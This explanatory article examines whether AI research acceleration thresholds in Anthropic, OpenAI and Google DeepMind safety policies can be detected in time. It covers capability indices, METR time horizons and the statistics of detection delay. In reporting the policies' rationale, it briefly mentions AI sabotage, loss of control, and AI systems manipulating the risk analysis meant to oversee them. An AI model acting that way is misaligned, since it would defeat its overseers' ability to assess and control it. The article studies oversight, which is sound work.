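# Whether AI research acceleration thresholds can be detected before they are crossed

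## What an acceleration threshold is

An acceleration threshold is a line in an AI company's safety policy, defined as a rate of AI progress compared with an earlier rate. The usual example is a doubling. The company plans certain precautions for when AI improves as much in one year as it used to in two, and AI's own work on the research plausibly explains a good part of the change. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, both have a threshold of this kind. Detecting the change in time is difficult because it takes several data points to establish a trend, and the company may have enough of them only after it has crossed the threshold.

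### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

AI research and development is the work of making better models. Researchers propose changes to how a model learns, engineers turn them into code, and both run experiments on large clusters of specialised chips and keep the changes that help. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI models now do a growing part of it, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes systems that have begun to automate more of their own development. Better models speed up the research, so the next improvement comes sooner.

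The loop can be worrying even if it does not run away. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, warns that new capabilities and new dangers, including loss of control of the AI system itself, could appear faster than the company's present practices can find and handle them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that speed makes every other risk on its list worse, since sabotage by AI systems and AI help with biological weapons would arrive in quick succession. Anthropic also worries that by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and may be good at manipulating it.

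This sort of safety policy names the dangerous capabilities the company will watch for, sets a threshold for each, and lists the protections that each threshold requires. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised at the time to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections ready before reaching the next level, and such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such a policy works only if the company can tell when it has reached a threshold.

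### Levels and rates

Most thresholds describe a level of capability, regardless of the pace of progress. For example, Anthropic has one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. An acceleration threshold describes a rate, and the difference is like that between distance and speed. A passenger can tell whether a car has passed the 100-kilometre post by looking out of the window, but needs at least two positions, a clock and a record of the morning's drive to tell whether the car is going twice as fast as it did that morning.

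AI progress has no speedometer, so suppose the passenger has none either and sees only a post every 50 kilometres. At 50 km/h, the car passes a post each hour. It passes one at noon and immediately doubles its speed. The passenger has no new information until 12:30, when the next post appears thirty minutes early. If the posts are exactly where they should be, this shows that the car has sped up. But if any post may be up to 15 kilometres out of place, two neighbouring posts could be only 25 kilometres apart, and a car still doing 50 km/h would cover that gap in the same half hour. The passenger therefore has to wait for more posts. Even those won't show whether the driver pressed the pedal or the road runs downhill, which matters if the driver's promise was about the pedal.

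For AI, the posts are new models, the misplacement is measurement error, and the slope is everything other than AI that speeds up research, such as more chips and staff. The quantity being measured is the pace multiplier, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a baseline period. At a multiplier of 2, one year brings as much progress as two baseline years. When progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic's illustration starts from a baseline year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in what the company calls effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress would then give a gain of roughly 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

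Levels can also be hard to assess. Anthropic's older policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Still, a company can test whether a single model has reached a level before releasing it, whereas measuring a rate takes more than a test of one model.

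### The texts side by side

Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a rate under the label AI R&D-5. Version 3.0 shortened the wording in February 2026, version 3.1 spelled it out again in April, and version 3.4 followed in July. The table compares these versions with the one rate in OpenAI's framework.

| Policy | Pace that counts | Baseline | Is a forecast enough? | Cause |
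|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Two years' growth in effective training compute within one year | Average rate, early 2018 to early 2024 | Yes ("observed or projected") | No separate test |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model "could compress" two years of progress into one | 2018–2024 | Yes, by the word "could" | The model |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help | Yes ("observe or expect") | Plausibly, in substantial part, automation of research or engineering |
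| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same | That expected rate and also the fastest extended rate on record without significant AI help | Yes | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | No | The model |

The 2025 version included figures that an outsider could at least have tried to calculate. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power behind frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3, though this last estimate was informal. Multiplied together, these make about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

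The February 2026 wording dropped the numbers, and readers pointed out that it was ambiguous. Anthropic explained in April that the wording could have meant a doubling of progress or of researchers' productivity, and that it meant progress. The two can differ greatly. A team that writes code twice as fast still waits just as long for its experiments to finish, so doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress.

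In April Anthropic also changed the baseline from a historical average to the pace it would expect today if AI contributed little, which nobody can observe. Under this baseline, progress can count as accelerated even when it is no faster than before. Suppose that progress without AI help would by now have slowed to half its old speed because the easy gains were gone, and that AI tools bring it back to exactly the old speed. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than it used to be. In July Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, reasoning that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway one, and it added the second comparison, with the fastest extended rate on record. It also now requires that a continuation of the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April the possibility was enough. Anthropic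 concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July change has mixed effects on detection. The threshold is now higher, because progress must be double both rates, but one of those rates is historical, so a company can compute it in advance. "Extended" means at least three model generations and applies to the baseline. The policy does not specify how long the faster pace must last.

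Since April, the policy has had a second way to meet the same threshold, defined by a level of capability. Models meet it if they could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold is met. Its experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final determination. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This deadline applies to individual models, and there is no separate one for a change in the pace of research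 that is spread over several models.

The requirements that follow from crossing a threshold have become less strict. In 2025 Anthropic required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and expected to require a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Alone, it plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI-development activity with AI systems checking them, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better searches for weaknesses in its own safeguards, and risk reports open to outside review. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard by making a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders could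 use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor, or strong evidence that all the competitors at its level can make such an argument and it has yet to match them.

Version 3.4 was still the latest in early November 2026, when Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company wants a further policy framework, which would treat the speed of research separately from the safeguards on particular models.

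OpenAI has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold is based on how much the model helps researchers, not on the pace of progress. When a model reaches it, OpenAI responds with a set of security controls. OpenAI has this level because the next one requires a lot of safety and security work, and the company wants much of that work done by the time a model gets there.

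The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two alternative indicators of it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does a research scientist's work at a superhuman standard. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. At this level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, a far stronger response than Anthropic's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

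OpenAI still used these levels in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI told the public in a separate notice that it could not rule out such capabilities. It is unclear whether the company would act on the same doubt about the rate of AI research progress.

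Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", some of which concern machine-learning research. The process in the September 2025 edition starts with early-warning evaluations, followed by a wider analysis of what the model can do and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a level. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

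### Leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI's distinction between lagging and leading indicators matters for all these policies. A lagging indicator moves only after the pace has changed, while a leading indicator should move before. In the car example, the count of posts is a lagging indicator and the position of the pedal is a leading one. Test scores of finished models are lagging indicators because, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the research that produced the models is already over by the time the scores show a faster trend. The share of research work that AI does might be a leading indicator. Leading indicators give earlier warning, but they can move without any acceleration following, just as a driver can press the pedal on a steep climb and go no faster.

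The indicator OpenAI calls leading, a superhuman AI research scientist, might appear only after research has sped up. Thousands of copies of a merely competent AI research scientist might speed up research a good deal before any model meets that much higher standard.

### The hindsight argument

The case against relying on acceleration thresholds is that they bind a company only in hindsight. It runs as follows.

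1. The threshold is a rate of progress.
2. Nobody can read a rate off one model, so the company must estimate it from measurements at several dates.
3. The measurements arrive slowly, because major new models come months apart, and each measurement carries error.
4. The company must also show the cause, because extra chips or staff would raise the pace too.
5. Therefore the company confirms a crossing only after it has happened.

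Anthropic accepts something close to the conclusion. Zinner reports that the company warned investors, in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its share sale, that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact.

The first two premises are enough to produce some delay, and the other two determine how much that delay matters. If a company is progressing at twice the baseline pace and needs six months to confirm it, it will make a year's worth of baseline progress in that time without the precautions that depend on the finding. Hardly anyone would object if confirmation took two weeks. The argument applies only to confirmation, and a company can still act on weaker evidence.

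Some of the wordings require less. Anthropic's "expect", like the earlier "projected", removes the need to wait for the data points in premise 2. On November 10, 2026, the company used that wording to declare the threshold met based on what it expected from future models. The noise remains as uncertainty in the forecast, which outsiders can check less easily than a trend. The word "plausible" weakens premise 4, since Anthropic need not prove that automation caused the doubling. The thresholds on levels (replacing the whole research staff, the superhuman scientist, the assistant for every researcher) do not depend on premise 1. Google DeepMind's practice of protecting early does not change the premises, but it reduces the harm from a late confirmation.

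OpenAI's lagging indicator measures a rate, depends on finished models, and requires that the model be the cause. Its definition also includes the words "for several months", so the condition cannot be met until those months have passed, however good the measurements are. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring fifteen months of 2024 progress, and six months would bring two and a half years. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the clause, puts the figure at about three years.

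## How the pace of AI progress is measured

To show that AI progress has doubled its pace, researchers need a measure that works both before and after the change. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rarely last that long. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Measuring progress over several years therefore requires combining results from many tests.

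### One score per model

The usual tool for this is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to AI models. Each model gets one number, its ability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a steepness. The formula that links them is:

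expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model far above that level should score close to 100%, and one far below it close to 0%. The steepness sets how quickly the score rises with ability in between.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each with a steepness of 0.1. Model A took only Easy and scored 80%, while model B took only Hard and scored 35%. Those two scores alone don't show which model is better, but model C took both benchmarks, scoring 73% on Easy and 27% on Hard, so its results can be used to compare their difficulty. Rearranged, the formula gives ability minus difficulty as ln(p / (1 − p)) divided by the steepness, where p is the score. Model C's ability is therefore 10 points above Easy's difficulty and 10 points below Hard's, which makes Hard 20 points harder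 than Easy. If Easy has a difficulty of 130, Hard has a difficulty of 150. Model A's ability is then 14 points above Easy's difficulty and model B's is 6 points below Hard's, so both models have an ability of 144.

In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the common scale depends on models like C, they left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation uses no dates or information about computing power, so it doesn't force the scores to rise steadily over time.

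The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates regularly, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The benchmarks vary a good deal in steepness, or how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. A large jump in ARC-AGI scores can therefore reflect a fairly modest gain in ability.

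The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

### Two lines and a ratio

To get from scores to a pace, analysts plot each model's score against its release date and usually keep only the frontier, meaning the models that beat everything released before them. They then fit a line that may bend once:

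score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is time and k is the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. The last term is zero before the breakpoint, so the score rises at b points a year until then and at b + c points a year afterwards. The slope ratio is (b + c) / b, and a ratio of 2 means that the score rises twice as fast after the breakpoint. To choose k, a computer tries many dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

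Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested for a bend in the trend using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. A bent line has more freedom than a straight one, so it always fits at least as well, but two standard criteria that penalise the extra freedom still favoured the bend, by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. The size and date of the bend are much less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

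Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95. It is the best-documented acceleration in AI's recent history, but they published it in December 2025, about twenty months after the date they gave for it. Some of that delay was avoidable, because the method was new and nobody had been running it month by month. There had also been an earlier hint in a different measure, described below.

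*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested the finding more stringently, using four metrics: the ECI, the time horizons measured by the nonprofit METR, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The first was a single straight line, and the second was a line with at most one bend. The third used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and for all other models. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

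A flexible curve can fit past data well but predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one data point and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the six months after each cutoff.

On three of the four metrics, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted better than the single straight line and were the best predictors overall. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the results do not establish an exact growth rate. On WeirdML V2, however, the single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code there and may not use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers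 have not trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML V2 record also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The exception matters because Anthropic's threshold refers to overall AI capabilities. The three metrics that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

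The link to reasoning models is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break. Over the same period, developers were also using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and giving models more computing power to answer with. Part of the mismatch in dates may come from the fitting method. In an update based on data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line starts in September 2024 almost five points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate. A single line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach that higher level, so it tends to date the break too early.

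A one-off jump in capabilities is a separate problem for policies based on the rate of progress. A jump brings future capabilities forward once, while a faster rate keeps bringing them forward. Right after a surprisingly strong model appears, it is impossible to tell from the data which of the two has happened.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic uses its own variant of the ECI, the AECI, which it introduced in April 2026 along with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the AECI applies the same formula to different data, which cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the internal results with the public ones, so a model's AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

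Epoch AI defines the frontier by the best model from any developer, while Anthropic's slope ratio uses only Anthropic's own models. Anthropic takes each model's score at its highest-scoring setting and excludes models that did not improve on their predecessors. Claude Opus 5, for example, did not count towards the slope ratio when it came out in July 2026. Anthropic also places the break at each of the three models before the newest one and reports a ratio for each, rather than searching for the best-fitting break.

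Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check whether the ratio held. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a turning point when it first appears. Its error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and outsiders cannot examine that selection because most of the tests are private. Anthropic reruns the whole fit whenever it adds data, so past scores change slightly with each report, though it says these changes are well within the error bars.

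### Time horizons

METR measures progress in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work.

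Time horizons have grown exponentially, so METR states the pace as a doubling time. Its original report, in March 2025, found a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the report also mentioned a possible speed-up since 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. This was an early hint of the break that Ho and colleagues later dated. In early 2026 METR revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and the faster trend held up. The tenfold yearly growth in the article's title is a doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice the old pace.

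Other analysts got different answers from METR's data. Epoch AI fitted a bent line to it and found that progress sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* put the change in February or March 2024. It also refitted the line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date of the change was late April 2024, but in one run out of twenty it was the beginning of 2023 or earlier.

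Horizon estimates above about 16 hours are unreliable. To locate the 50% point, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails, but its set has few tasks that take people more than two working days. If a model can complete most of the set, its estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The uncertainty intervals had begun to widen well before estimates reached 16 hours. METR put GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes, with an upper bound 1.8 times as high. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4.8 hours, with an upper bound of 20 hours, over four times as high. The measure is therefore least reliable for the newest models, and an acceleration threshold depends most on their scores.

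### How the choices move the answer

Whether progress appears to have doubled can depend entirely on the choice of breakpoint. For example, Epoch AI's public frontier from OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) onwards can be split into stretches, with a line drawn from the first model in each stretch to the last. The slopes of these lines are in index points a year.

| Break placed at | Last model counted | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
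|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 11.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 11.5 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 9.5 | 21.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 9.5 | 18.2 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro are two months and 0.3 points apart, but choosing one over the other changes the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one from 1.3 to 1.9. Leaving out the latest model as well raises it above 2. Epoch AI draws one straight line through the same period. A fit that uses every point varies less, but Anthropic's own ratios for Mythos Preview still ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those ratios. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is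 one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. In the second case, the slope after the break covers only two months and ends in a single model.

The choice of baseline period matters about as much. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by an average of 0.55 units a year on their original scale across their whole record. The pace since April 2024, 0.689 units a year, is 1.25 times that average but 1.95 times the pace before April 2024. On the ECI, twice the pace before the break is about 17 points a year, only slightly more than the frontier's actual pace in 2024 and 2025. Twice the pace after the break is about 31 points a year. Anthropic's July 2026 policy supports using the higher figure if AI contributed little to the faster period, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended rate achieved without significant AI help.

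The measured pace also depends on whose models go into the index. Of the 13 reasoning models on Epoch AI's frontier, OpenAI made ten and Anthropic one, so the public frontier provides very little information about Anthropic's own pace. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the best score from any developer rose by 12.5 points, while Anthropic's best rose by 18. Anthropic started well behind and finished in front, so part of its gain was catching up, which can be easier than advancing the frontier because rivals have already shown what is possible.

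Public indices date a model by its release, which may come long after the research. If a developer shortens the wait between finishing and releasing its models from six months to three over the course of a year, the public sees fifteen months of progress in twelve, a pace multiplier of 1.25, even though the pace of research has not changed. Holding models back makes progress look slower. In September 2026 Anthropic mentioned two internal models that it had no plans to release, which a public index cannot include. A company can measure its own unreleased models, so it could detect an acceleration well before outsiders do.

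Saturated benchmarks add noise at the top of the scale. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% adds 0.8 points to a model's estimated ability, while a rise from 95% to 97% adds more than 5. A few ambiguous questions can account for two percentage points. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error bars on the score that seemed to bend the trend. New, harder tests help only gradually. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests while few models do well on them.

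Measured progress also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the public index's existing trend. A passage from a later Anthropic report, quoted under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, puts the same model 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index, which is about five months ahead of schedule. In the method of Ho and colleagues, even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

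Developers also influence the result by training for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a well-known programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a developer concentrates on programming and the index contains many programming tests, the index will speed up more than general ability does. One possible response is to replace the single score with several. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* estimates four abilities for each model. This describes the models more accurately, but a company would then have to decide which ability's rate of progress must double to meet the threshold.

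The main problem is that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in anything else. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. Changing the index's zero point or unit does not affect the slope ratio, because those changes cancel when one slope is divided by the other. But stretching some parts of the scale more than others can change the ratio. Ho and colleagues found that each unit on their original scale corresponds to about a 40-fold increase in METR's time horizon. A straight line on their scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so the same progress measured in hours would be constantly accelerating. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubled rate of progress in overall capabilities, but the policy does not specify the units.

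Effective compute, the unit in Anthropic's 2025 policy, has a clearer meaning. It counts how much more computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old algorithms. But it is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. The plausible range ran from no improvement to 50-fold, depending on which family of models they used to calibrate the estimate.

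## How long it takes to confirm a change of pace

Even after a company has settled on an index, a baseline and a list of models, it has to wait to confirm a change of pace, because a few noisy scores fit many different slopes. This detection delay depends on how noisy the scores are, how often new models arrive, and how far the new pace is from the pace the company wants to rule out.

### A worked example

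This example uses invented numbers close to those of real indices. An index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the true pace multiplier is 2. A new frontier model appears every two months, and its score falls about 2 points above or below the trend, independently of the other scores. An analyst knows the old slope exactly and when the change happened, and fits a straight line to the scores of the models released since.

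The standard error of a slope, its typical error from noise alone, is the scatter divided by a measure of how widely the dates are spread. For evenly spaced models the formula is:

standard error = s / (d × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

Here s is the scatter in points, d is the spacing in years and n is the number of models. Four models at two-month intervals lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from their midpoint. The squares of those distances add to 20, and the square root of 20 is 4.47, which gives 4.47 months, or 0.373 years. Dividing a scatter of 2 points by 0.373 years gives a standard error of 5.4 points a year. With ten models the standard error falls to 1.3, because each extra model adds a measurement and also lengthens the period the line covers.

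The analyst rules out a slower pace if it lies more than two standard errors below the estimate. If the slower pace is the true one, this test wrongly rules it out about 2% of the time. The table shows how long it takes to rule out a slower pace. The middle column assumes the estimate is exactly 30. Noise will push the estimate below 30 half the time, and the test will then fail, so the last column gives the wait for an 80% chance of success.

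| Pace to rule out | Wait if the estimate is exactly right | Wait for a four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| No change (15 points a year) | 4 models, 6 months | 5 models, 8 months |
| 1.5x (22.5 points a year) | 6 models, 10 months | 7 models, 12 months |
| 1.8x (27 points a year) | 10 models, 18 months | 12 models, 22 months |

After eight months, five models are almost enough to rule out 1.5x. The lower edge of the estimate is 22.4 points, just below the 22.5 needed.

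In this example, it takes about half a year to learn that the pace has changed, and a year and a half or more to learn that it has nearly doubled. The test can't correctly show that the pace has more than doubled, because the true pace is exactly 2x. The lower edge of the estimated range rises towards 30 points a year but passes it only in the 2% of tests that go wrong. Confirming that a company has passed a 2x threshold therefore requires a true pace well above 2x. Confirmation takes 18 months at 2.2x, which is 3 points a year above the threshold, ten months at 2.5x, and six months at 3x.

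These waits count from the first model on the new trend, so they leave out the months of research behind it.

### Noise, spacing and an uncertain past

The wait depends on how scattered the data points are and how far apart they are, though less than one might hope. These figures are the months needed to confirm a change of pace if the estimate is exactly right.

| Scatter (points) | One model every | No change | 1.5x | 1.8x |
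|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 months | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 months | 10 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 month | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The wait grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the scatter and the cube root of the spacing between releases. Halving the scatter cuts the wait by over a third, while releasing models twice as often cuts it by about a fifth. A company would need to release eight times as many models to halve the wait through releases alone.

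Even that overstates the benefit, because the formula assumes that the scores are independent. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay examines a chart of Anthropic's models that METR published in November 2026. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, the two scores in each pair probably share much of their error, and counting them separately makes the slope look more certain than it is.

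The assumption that the analyst knows the old slope matters more. The old slope also comes from noisy scores, and the baseline period doesn't get longer while the company waits. Suppose the baseline lasted 18 months and contained ten models. Its slope then has a standard error of 1.3 points a year. To rule out 1.8x, the analyst compares the new slope with 1.8 times the old one, which raises that error to 2.4. The test needs a combined error below 1.5, which no number of new models can achieve. Even with unlimited data on the new pace, the baseline would have to contain at least 14 models over 26 months of steady progress.

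Anthropic's historical baseline is the fastest extended rate on record, which can be based on as few as three model generations. Picking the fastest of several short stretches tends to select one where errors made progress look faster than it was. This bias sets the threshold too high and further delays confirmation.

The breakpoint is also uncertain. If the analyst places it four months too early, the fit includes two models from the slow period, and six months after the true change, a real doubling of pace looks like 1.6x. Trying many dates and keeping the best one can overstate the change, because each added date makes it more likely that one will produce a steep line by chance. With ten candidate dates, the analyst needs a margin of about 2.8 standard errors to keep the overall risk of error at 2%, which lengthens the wait to rule out 1.8x from 18 months to 22. That margin is somewhat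 too strict, because neighbouring dates give similar results.

An analyst can save time by assuming that the new line starts exactly where the old one ended. Ruling out 1.8x then takes 12 months. But if the assumption is wrong, a one-off jump looks like a faster pace. Suppose a model gains 5 extra points at once and progress then continues at the old 15 points a year. After six months, a line forced to start at the old level rises by 28 points a year, which looks like a 1.9x acceleration even though the pace hasn't changed.

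METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a fit of this kind to real data, with similar results. According to Globaia, a group that publishes charts on AI, the fitted slope was about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. After about a year of faster progress, the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The worked example gives 1.7 to 2.3 after a year, but METR's interval should be wider because METR also had to estimate the old slope. Neither interval accounts for disagreements over method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Data from more models would narrow the intervals, but not necessarily the range of estimates across methods.

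### Faster alarms and false alarms

The test above suits an analyst who looks at the data once. A company watching for an acceleration checks the data again with each new model, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s, originally to help factories notice when a machine had started making bad parts.

The standard solution is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. In the example, a new model used to gain 2.5 points on its predecessor and now gains 5, so the halfway value is 3.75. For each new model, the company takes the gain, subtracts 3.75 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. If it rises above a chosen level, say 4 points, the alarm sounds. Suppose four models gain 5.5, 3, 6 and 5.5 points. The total goes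 to 1.75, 1, 3.25 and 5, so the alarm sounds at the fourth model. Because the total resets at zero, the company doesn't have to guess when the change began.

The alarm level determines how often the company will be wrong. These figures are approximate and based on each gain varying independently by about 2 points around its average.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real doubling |
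|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 points | 10 years | 7.5 months |
| 7.5 points | 100 years | 13 months |

A cleverer rule would not avoid this trade-off. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a lower limit on the delay of any detection rule, assuming the change happens at the worst possible time. As false alarms become rarer, the average delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time between them. In the example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about three models, or six months, to the delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's rule is the best possible by Lorden's standard.

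A CUSUM alarm establishes less than the slope test does. The total tends to rise at any pace above 1.5x, so the alarm would also sound, a little later, at a steady 1.7x. The alarm can quickly show that the pace has changed, but a company that needs to know whether it has doubled still has to measure the new slope.

### Delay written into the policy

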